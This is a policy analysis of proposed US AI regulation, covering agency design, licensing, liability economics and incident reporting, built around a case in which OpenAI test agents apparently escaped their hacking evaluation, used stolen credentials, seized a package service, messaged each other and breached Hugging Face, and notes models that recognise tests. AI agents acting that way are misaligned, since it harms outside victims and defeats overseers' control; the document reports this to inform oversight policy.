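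Privacy law is their main example. In 1973, a federal advisory committee recommended a general code for handling personal records, but the Privacy Act that Congress passed a year later applied only to federal agencies. Congress then regulated private companies one industry or scandal at a time. It protected video rental records in 1988, for instance, after a reporter obtained those of a Supreme Court nominee.

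Their agency would therefore regulate more than frontier models. It would enforce rules on safety testing and transparency, promote competition, and protect data from surveillance and theft. They argue that these subjects belong together because developers train models on data from the web and data brokers, rent computing power from cloud companies, and reach customers through search engines, browsers and app stores. A law covering only a few frontier developers would leave those markets unchanged.

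Combining the powers could help with testing. An agency that already supervised cloud companies could learn who was starting a very large training run, and one with powers over competition could notice if a safety rule was keeping new companies out. But a broad agency would take longer to create and would face more opposition. It would also overlap with the work of the FTC and the Justice Department, which already enforce antitrust law. AI Now Institute's *Establishing a Regulatory Perimeter* raises the same problem for AI regulators in general, since existing agencies already have authority over many uses of AI. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later, largely by taking over powers and staff from other agencies. An AI agency would have fewer experienced staff to take over.

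Crowell & Moring report that Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The bill would ban the release of superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public. Its criteria for superintelligence include the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems and keep running when a person tries to shut it down. OpenAI's agents broke into secured systems in July, so the reach of the ban would depend heavily on whether a model had to meet all the criteria or only some. The pause would put great pressure on Congress to create the agency, but opponents of AI could prolong the pause by blocking the agency.

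Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan in November, wants an independent safety agency. Blair Levin, a former chief of staff at the Federal Communications Commission, also called for a separate agency to oversee AI and the digital economy, according to Broadband Breakfast's *New Expert Agency May Be Necessary to Regulate Digital Economy, Say Panelists* (2026).

A new regulator's independence from the president is now difficult to guarantee. On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president can remove FTC commissioners at will, overturning a precedent from 1935. *FTC's Changing Model Raises Questions About Its Mission* (Legal 500, 2026) describes the effects. In *The AI Regulatory Commission*, Cass Sunstein (2026) prefers an independent commission of about five members but thinks the Constitution, as the Court now reads it, probably rules one out.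 He suggests that a president could publicly promise to remove members only for good cause, though no court could enforce that promise.

Whether the president can fire officials matters more for a licensing agency than for a testing laboratory. If a president can fire the people who issue licenses, he can press them to approve an ally's model and delay a critic's. Congress could still require written reasons for each decision and give companies a right to challenge it in court.

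### What approval needs: drugs and reactors

Since 1962, a company that wants to sell a new drug has had to provide "substantial evidence" that the drug works and evidence that it is safe. The company pays for the trials. It gives the drug to one group of patients and usually a placebo or an existing treatment to another, then compares the groups on outcomes it chose in advance. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews the data, and its inspectors visit factories and trial sites to check that the records are genuine.

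A company that wants to run a nuclear reactor must submit a detailed safety analysis to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The commission checks designs against published limits. For example, a rule from the 1970s capped the temperature of the metal casing around the fuel at 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit in an accident where the reactor loses its coolant. The commission also stations inspectors at operating plants.

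Both systems depend on a measurable standard, evidence that the applicant has to supply, and inspectors who can check it. S. 2938 would largely meet the need for evidence, because developers would have to provide their weights, code and data. Its testers could do some of the inspectors' work, although the bill does not mention visits to laboratories. The bill contains no standard, but the program's test results are supposed to help officials write one.

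### Whether AI tests can supply a standard

In an August 2026 letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), five Democratic senators asked the administration what public standards it used to decide that a model was too risky. No threshold had been published, partly because officials had not been open, but also because the science is immature.

AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, argues that attacking a model to find its flaws does not substantiate a claim that it is safe or that it works, and regulators normally demand both. The arithmetic supports this view. Suppose testers run a model *n* times and never see a particular failure. If the model really fails with probability *p* on each run, and the runs are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives the highest failure rate that the testers cannot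 confidently rule out:

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 test runs without a failure, testers can be 95 percent confident that the model fails less than once in 1,000 runs. But a model that handles ten million requests a day could still fail almost 10,000 times daily. Ruling out a failure rate of one in ten million with the same confidence would take about 30 million runs without a failure.

Drug trials have the same limit. A trial with 3,000 patients can easily miss a side effect that harms one person in 10,000, so the FDA also collects reports of injuries after a drug goes on sale. A system for approving AI models would need similar reports after deployment, but S. 2938 does not require them.

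The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. A drug has a fixed chemical makeup, and companies apply for approval to market it for particular diseases. A general-purpose model has no such limits, and a customer can change what it can do by connecting it to new tools. Researchers have found that some models can recognize a test and behave differently during it, so a model might pass only because it detected the test.

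These problems are much less serious when a test finds a danger. If a model repeatedly breaks into a realistic copy of a utility's network, officials do not need millions of runs to know that it has that ability. Current tests can therefore justify refusing or restricting a model, but not certifying it as safe. An accurate licensing law would describe a passing result as a finding that the model did not show specified dangerous abilities under specified conditions.

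A regulator could also set measurable standards for the developer's conduct. An inspector can check whether a test environment has a route to the internet, whether alarms reach someone with authority to stop a test, and who has access to the weights. Nuclear regulators at first worked in a similar way, licensing commercial reactors under engineering rules from the 1950s, before the first comprehensive estimate of accident probabilities in 1975. But those rules rested on a much better understanding of how a reactor works than anyone has of how a frontier model works.

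### Delay, competition and capture

The FDA aims to finish a standard review about ten months after accepting an application. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took about six years to certify a small reactor designed by NuScale. Frontier developers release new models every few months, so a model would be obsolete before it was approved on either timetable.

Congress can reduce the delay by setting a deadline and deciding what happens when officials miss it. Under the drug law of 1938, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, though the agency could extend the period. This let officials block a dangerous drug but not stop a safe one by doing nothing. A similar rule would work for AI only if the agency had enough staff to finish its tests in time. Supporters of a statute also object that the existing informal process is unpredictable. The five senators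 in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight* warn that customers may switch to Chinese models if they fear that Washington will suddenly cut off American ones.

Licensing can also protect established companies, since they can afford lawyers and long reviews more easily than new competitors. The 10^26 threshold excludes most startups from S. 2938, but a small company that substantially modified a large open-weight model could become a covered developer. A fine of $1 million a day would bankrupt many startups within weeks. A revenue or spending test like the FRONTIER Act's would exempt these small companies, but it would also exempt one that removed a dangerous model's safeguards.

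The International Center for Law & Economics wants agencies to estimate a rule's effects on market entry before adopting it. It also argues that the government can gain by waiting, because it will know more later. This is a reasonable argument for a program like S. 2938's, which would collect information before Congress decided on permanent rules. It is a weaker argument for doing nothing, because private companies hold most of the relevant information and, without such a program, officials may get it only after an accident.

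Like the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold, the bill's threshold could become outdated as training methods improve. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only if Congress passed a resolution approving it and the president signed it, or Congress overrode his veto, which in practice is almost as hard as passing a new law. The seven-year expiry date meets ICLE's demand that AI rules expire unless lawmakers renew them, but the threshold may stop working after only two years. Congress could let the agency add models based on their test scores instead, as Hassabis proposed for his standards body.

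Industry could also gain too much influence over the agency. Transformer's *How to fill Congress’s AI knowledge gap* reports that Meta spent $26 million on lobbying in 2025 and Google $16.5 million, while Anthropic and OpenAI together spent $6 million. Like the Commerce Department's testing center, a licensing agency would struggle to match industry salaries, and its staff might hope to work later for the companies whose models they judge.

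Supporters of binding rules reply that the companies have even more influence when they set the rules themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and other groups in a September letter asking the Senate for enforceable standards written by the government. The groups also want mandatory independent evaluation of models both before internal use and before release, which goes well beyond S. 2938.

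Publishing test results would let outsiders see whether an agency was favoring a company. Blumenthal said his bill would give the public the information it needs to benefit from AI and avoid its dangers, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill*. But the tests would be classified, and the bill requires only a report to the developer and a yearly plan for Congress.

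## Whether enforcement would come too late: one incident under each proposal

The Trump administration expects developers to take care because victims can sue them and prosecutors can charge them. In the 1980s, the legal economist Steven Shavell of Harvard Law School studied how well such threats work, with hazards such as pollution in mind, and his answer applies fairly directly to AI laboratories.

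### When the threat of paying is enough

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984) compares making people pay for the harm they cause with setting safety rules in advance, using four considerations. Two count against relying on liability: a company may be unable to pay for all the harm it does, and it may never be sued. The third, knowledge, often favors liability, because a company usually understands its own risks better than an official does and liability lets it choose its own precautions. The fourth is administrative cost. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2008) cites estimates that lawsuits cost a dollar or more for every dollar a victim receives. But courts are needed only after an accident, while a regulator also has to check companies that never cause one.

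Shavell (1983), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, expressed the first two problems mathematically. Let *x* be what a company spends on precautions, *p*(*x*) the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm if one happens. Society does best if the company minimizes the total cost of precautions and expected harm:

x + p(x) · h

But suppose the company can lose at most *y*, and the probability that it has to answer for an accident in court is *q*. It will then minimize

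x + p(x) · q · min(h, y)

The company spends too little whenever *q* is less than one or *y* is less than *h*.

For example, suppose a $100 million precaution would halve a 1 percent chance of a $100 billion disaster. Lowering the probability by half a percentage point would save $500 million in expected harm, five times the precaution's cost. Now suppose the developer can lose at most $20 billion and courts would hold it liable half the time. Its own expected saving is 0.005 × 0.5 × $20 billion, or $50 million, which is half what the precaution costs, so it declines.

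In this example, the limit on what the company can lose matters more than its chance of escaping liability. A developer that could pay the full $100 billion would save $250 million by taking the precaution, even if it escaped liability half the time, so it would buy it. If a developer were certain to be held liable but could lose only $20 billion, it would save $100 million, the same as the precaution costs, and would have no financial reason to prefer either choice.

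Courts can raise damages to make up for the chance that a company escapes liability. If a company pays for only half of its accidents, doubling the damages restores the right incentive. This works for a $1 billion accident but not for a $100 billion disaster, because a developer that can lose only $20 billion is indifferent between a judgment for $100 billion and one for $200 billion.

The calculation assumes strict liability, under which a company pays for harm even if it was careful. American courts more often apply a negligence rule, under which a careful company pays nothing. If a court would treat the precaution as reasonable care, buying it would remove the developer's liability and double the expected saving to $100 million, which only matches the cost. The court would also have to judge correctly, after the disaster, what a careful laboratory should have done.

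Another weakness of a negligence rule, which Shavell illustrates with research and development, is that it controls how carefully a company does something but not how often. A developer that takes reasonable care in each hacking test has no reason under the rule to run fewer tests, even if some risk remains every time.

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody can measure a 1 percent chance of an AI disaster. The $20 billion limit on what a developer could pay is also too low for some companies. Google's parent company earns more than $100 billion a year in profit and could pay more. The limit is more realistic for a smaller developer, or for one that lenders and investors would abandon after a disaster.

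In Shavell's 1983 model, combining regulation with liability is often best. A regulator who cannot see each company's risk has to set one standard for everyone, which will be too strict for some companies and too lax for others. Liability then pushes the most dangerous companies to do more than the minimum, so the minimum can be lower than it would be without liability. This is a reason for a federal safety law to leave companies open to lawsuits even when they comply with it, unless they are so unlikely to pay damages that liability adds nothing.

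The usual assumption that a company understands its own risks better than a regulator does is also weaker for frontier AI. OpenAI knew far more than any official about its test environment, but its incident-response leaders did not understand in early July that the agents were communicating. An extension of Shavell's model covers risks that a regulator understands better than companies do. A federal office that received reports from every developer might notice a pattern that no single company could see.

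### What threats, injunctions and early warnings can do

The strongest reply is that the prospect of punishment after harm still influences decisions made before it. The threat of prison does not depend on whether a company can pay, and Shavell lists criminal liability among the responses to companies that cannot. But executives have to believe that they could be convicted. Intent is hard to prove under the hacking law, so the threat is fairly weak, though it may grow stronger as incidents accumulate.

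Courts can also order a company to stop. On September 29, 2026, a New York nonprofit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *OpenAI is sued over the rogue agents that hacked Hugging Face* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the group is asking the court to bar OpenAI, including its agents, from accessing computer systems without authorization, and is not seeking damages. The suit relies on California's anti-hacking law and cites another state law that prevents a company from using the defense that its AI caused the harm on its own. OpenAI called the case "completely without merit."

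A judge could attach contempt penalties to such an order, which would add to existing law. But the group filed its suit 80 days after the intrusion at Hugging Face began, and no outsider knew enough to sue before July 11. The order it seeks would also mostly repeat a duty that OpenAI already has, and courts are wary of injunctions that tell someone to obey the law without specifying how. An order to keep hacking tests off any network with a route to the internet would be easier to enforce, but the plaintiff would need inside information to ask for it.

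Another reply is that smaller failures tend to precede large disasters, leaving time to act. The Hugging Face case supports this. According to OpenAI, an agent that could not finish a spreadsheet task tried to attack the company's package service on May 8 and failed. On May 13 another agent used a Hugging Face user's exposed access token to look for a missing file. On May 26 agents found six more tokens and used them to create a repository on Hugging Face's platform, where one agent set up a web proxy. OpenAI has no evidence connecting this activity to the July attack. Still, its agents had used other people's Hugging Face accounts more than six weeks before the break-in, and a warning would have given Hugging Face a reason to look for similar activity.

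Small incidents help only if someone who can act hears about them and understands them. All of these warnings stayed inside OpenAI.

The last reply is that early rules may target the wrong risk. Most of the federal effort in June 2026 concerned what customers and foreign governments might do with a released model. The next month's break-in came from a model that OpenAI never intended to release, during a test meant to make its products safer. A law that only required more hacking tests would have created more chances for such an accident, because developers run these tests with safeguards turned off. This is a good argument against a detailed rulebook based on guesses, but a weaker one against rules on isolating tests and following up alarms, which would have been sensible whatever the agents did next.

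### How long intrusions can go unnoticed

Detection affects Shavell's *q* because a victim who never notices an intrusion will not sue. Shavell argues that liability works best when victims naturally observe how they were harmed, and that regulation has an advantage when finding this out takes official effort.

By that standard, liability is a poor fit for Anthropic's three intrusions. According to Anadolu Agency, the faulty tests dated back to April 2026, and Anthropic disclosed the intrusions on July 30. It found them in the review that followed OpenAI's announcement on July 21, so an intrusion in April would have gone unnoticed for about three months. The two victims that had detected nothing could not have sued anyone or called the police until Anthropic came forward.

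The reason the tests failed also helps explain the delay. Anthropic told its models that they had no internet access, as Mondaq reports, but a configuration mistake had left some test environments connected. A company that believes a test is offline has little reason to watch for outside traffic. Officials would have believed the same thing if they had relied on Anthropic's description of its tests.

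OpenAI's other incidents also surfaced late. According to the complaint in the San Francisco case, the May attack on RubyGems and the agents' access to Australian government websites both came to light only after July. OpenAI's acknowledgment that its models had entered Australian government systems was in the news by September 29, and Johnson cites it as a sign that such events had become "seemingly routine." An OpenAI team noticed the agents' first use of the internet around the time it happened, on May 26, but it did not become public until a conference talk on August 5, 71 days later. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed the dates from a video of that talk.

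Hugging Face caught the intruders within days, much faster than most victims do. But it went to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Investigators might have identified OpenAI without its help, because the address of OpenAI's package service appeared in Hugging Face's evidence. That would have taken time, though, and another developer's agents might not leave such an obvious clue.

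### What a company has to keep

An investigator who arrives two or three months late depends on whatever the company has saved. Ordinary server logs are not enough for an incident involving agents, because they record what a program did but not the task it was trying to complete or the reasoning behind its actions. A full investigation would need:

- the agents' instructions, reasoning records, messages to one another and use of tools, with times;
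- network and login records, including which credentials each agent used;
- the exact version of the model, and a list of the safeguards that staff had turned off;
- the test itself, including its scoring program and any tasks that were impossible to solve;
- copies of the affected machines and storage, made before anyone repaired them;
- alarms, staff messages and the decisions to continue, pause or restart the test.

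The model matters because investigators may want to run it again. Its behavior varies between attempts, so they may need hundreds of them to learn whether a break-in was a fluke. A version with further training might behave differently.

Preserving evidence can conflict with ending the danger. OpenAI kept a copy of the package service's storage when it took the service offline on July 5. According to Willison's timeline, the company also deleted the agents' messages, which it could have done while still keeping a copy. After the July 19 alarm, responders wiped and reinstalled compromised machines and began rebuilding the surrounding systems. Hugging Face also rebuilt machines. Both companies had good reasons to rebuild, but rebuilding a machine destroys the traces on it unless someone copies them first.

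The credentials that revealed the link to Hugging Face on July 20 were in files that OpenAI had saved from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. If OpenAI had deleted those files during its cleanup, it might have treated the alarm as a purely internal matter.

Evidence also has to be kept out of the agents' reach. On July 19, agents from a different OpenAI model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in a readable part of the package service, and used them to regain administrator access.

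No general federal rule requires a developer to keep all this. Courts expect companies to preserve relevant records once they reasonably anticipate a lawsuit, and destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is a crime, even if the investigation has not started. Neither rule prevents a company from deleting old logs on schedule before it knows about a problem. The state laws leave the same gap, as LaRoche points out. The AI Kill Switch Act would require a company to save a model's weights and operating records, but only once it received an order, and by then records of the earlier warnings might be gone.

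A useful rule would therefore require developers to start keeping records before any incident and to retain them for as long as detection can take. By one account, the government learned of most of Anthropic's stray visa applications 14 months after an agent filed them, so a 90-day retention period would have been far too short. Long storage is expensive and raises privacy concerns when the records contain customers' conversations, though those concerns are much weaker for records of internal tests.

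The rule should also cover the investigators' access. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research to examine only the events of July 7 to July 13. That period excluded the message board in May, the first takeover of the package service in June and the attacks on OpenAI's own systems on July 19. An official with subpoena power could have chosen a different period to examine.

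### When the reporting period would begin

Debate over incident reports usually concerns the deadline, which is 15 days for California and the Kill Switch Act and 72 hours for New York, Illinois and the FRONTIER Act. In this case, which event starts the reporting period matters more than how long the period is. The table shows when a report would have been due if the period had started with each of four discoveries at OpenAI.

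| What OpenAI discovered | Date | Due within 72 hours | Due within 15 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| An agent had reached the internet without permission | Around May 26 | May 29 | June 10 |
| An alarm led to a hacking test that was still running | June 27 | June 30 | July 12 |
| Agents controlled the package service | July 5 | July 8 | July 20 |
| The agents were linked to the Hugging Face attack | July 20 | July 23 | August 4 |

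If only an attack on an outside company had to be reported, even an instant report would have reached officials a week after the intrusion ended. If the July 5 takeover had to be reported, a report would have been due three days before the intrusion began under a 72-hour deadline, and on the day OpenAI made the connection under a 15-day deadline.

California's law was in force but probably did not require a report on any of these dates. It counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. A separate category, for a model that deceives its developer to escape controls, might have applied, but it excludes tests designed to provoke such behavior and requires that the behavior show a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

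A report on July 8 would not necessarily have prevented the attack. OpenAI would probably have written that agents had compromised an internal software service, and that it had taken the service offline, fixed the weaknesses it knew about, told the supplier and resumed testing. Officials could easily have concluded that the problem was solved. The most important fact was that agents were passing messages to one another. Responders had noticed this on June 27, but the company's leaders had not learned how significant it was. If the reporting form had included direct questions about whether agents had communicated, reached the internet or obtained credentials, the answers might have brought it to the attention of both the leaders and the government.

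### The break-in under each arrangement

The next table treats each arrangement as if it were already operating in spring 2026, as described in its latest published text. Only the first, third and fourth rows are based on powers or programs that actually existed by the time of the break-in.

| Arrangement | Duty on OpenAI | When officials would have learned | Who could have acted | Before July 11? |
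|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing criminal and consumer law | No duty to report | By July 16 from the victim; OpenAI's role by July 21 | FBI, prosecutors and FTC, mostly after harm | No |
| White House Accord and task force | Promise to monitor models in training; instruction to disclose incidents, with no penalty | Immediately, if OpenAI counted the early warnings as incidents | OpenAI's managers and board; the task force could ask | Only if OpenAI agreed |
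| Federal testing before release | None for a model not meant for release | Not through this program | Nobody | No |
| Export-control order | License for foreign users, if Commerce required one | Not through this process | Commerce, over foreign access only | No |
| Hassabis's industry-funded watchdog | Tests before release; internal security encouraged | During an inspection, if Congress authorized them | The watchdog or its supervising agency | Unlikely |
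| FRONTIER Act | Report a "loss of control" within 72 hours | May 29 at the earliest; July 23 on a narrow reading | Commerce secretary, if the risk was imminent and catastrophic | Possibly |
| AEGIS draft | Report serious incidents | Depends on whether the early warnings counted | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Unlikely |
| AI Kill Switch Act | None for the prototype | Not through this act, unless GPT-5.6 Sol was covered | Homeland Security secretary, after a covered incident | No |
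| AI Risk Evaluation Act | Hand over information on request | When the Energy Department asked | Nobody could halt a test | No |

The programs that begin with a release would not cover the prototype, because OpenAI planned never to release it. OpenAI describes the prototype as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of its most capable products. Sol shows another limit of testing before release. OpenAI had already discussed Sol with the government and offered it to approved customers when some Sol agents took part in the attack. Those agents were running with fewer safeguards than the commercial version, so a satisfactory review of that version would have provided little information about them.

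The Kill Switch Act would probably not have applied either. It excludes in-house models such as the prototype, Sol was too new to clearly meet the revenue test, and OpenAI could have argued that the exclusion for structured testing covered everything the agents did.

The FRONTIER Act comes closest to allowing timely enforcement because it covers internal use and has a short reporting deadline. If officials had treated the agents' control of the package service as a loss of control, they would have received a report by July 8. The under secretary could then have demanded an extra assessment from the licensed evaluator, assuming OpenAI was in the top tier. A stop order would have been harder to justify because the agents had not seriously harmed anyone outside OpenAI before July 11, and a compromised package server is weak evidence of an imminent catastrophe. Under AEGIS, officials would have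 had to convince a judge before stopping anything, and they would have been even less likely to succeed on those facts.

A stop order would also have taken time to carry out. OpenAI needed six days after the July 19 alarm to halt all training and use of the prototype, and on July 29 it found and shut down another version from the same family. A company under a government order might have moved faster, but it would still have had to find every copy.

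A narrower rule would have had a better chance. OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations two days after discovering the takeover of the package service. If the law had required the tests to stay paused until an independent expert confirmed the agents were contained, no official would have had to predict a catastrophe. The expert might have missed the unknown flaw that the agents used next. But even a week's delay would have kept these tests from running on July 11, and a careful expert might have asked why a hacking test needed a package service that could reach the internet.

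Some groups want independent evaluation before any internal use. By Willison's account, OpenAI began training the persistent model on June 11, a month before the attack, so this rule could have brought in outside evaluators early. The rule would also apply to many harmless experiments. Evaluators who examined only the model could have missed the weakness in the systems around it.

### Harms that later action can and cannot repair

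How much a delay matters depends on the harm. Hugging Face replaced the stolen credentials and rebuilt its servers, and the altered code never reached a product. A court could still award compensation for that work. The agents' copying of private code is harder to undo, since nobody can prove that no other copy exists, but the damage was limited. For an accident like this, an investigation that starts in August can still achieve most of its purpose.

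The same is true of many slower harms. If a model gives poor financial advice or treats job applicants unfairly, evidence accumulates, and regulators can order changes that protect future customers and applicants. Waiting may even improve the rule, because officials will know what went wrong. These changes do not help the people already harmed, some of whom will have lost a house or a career. But the harm grows gradually, so acting after six months prevents much of the harm that would have occurred over the next five years.

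A later order can do very little about a pathogen that has already spread, or a model whose weights have been stolen and copied. Compensation cannot help people who have died, and once claims far exceed a developer's assets, larger claims do not increase its loss. These are also the cases in which Shavell's formula predicts the weakest incentives. Some computer attacks fall between the two groups. A self-copying program may be easy to stop on one machine in its first hour and almost impossible to remove a day later, so 72 hours and 15 days can both be too long.

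The main bills do not distinguish between reversible and irreversible harm when they set the conditions for a stop order. The FRONTIER Act and AEGIS measure harm in deaths, injuries and dollars. A $2 billion outage that engineers could repair in a day would exceed the damage threshold, but the theft of a dangerous model's weights would exceed it only if officials could predict what the thieves would do with them. Congress could require less proof of imminence where the harm could not be reversed, while keeping the order very short and requiring a judge to review it immediately. The lower standard would lead to more false alarms, and a developer could lose several days of work to each one.
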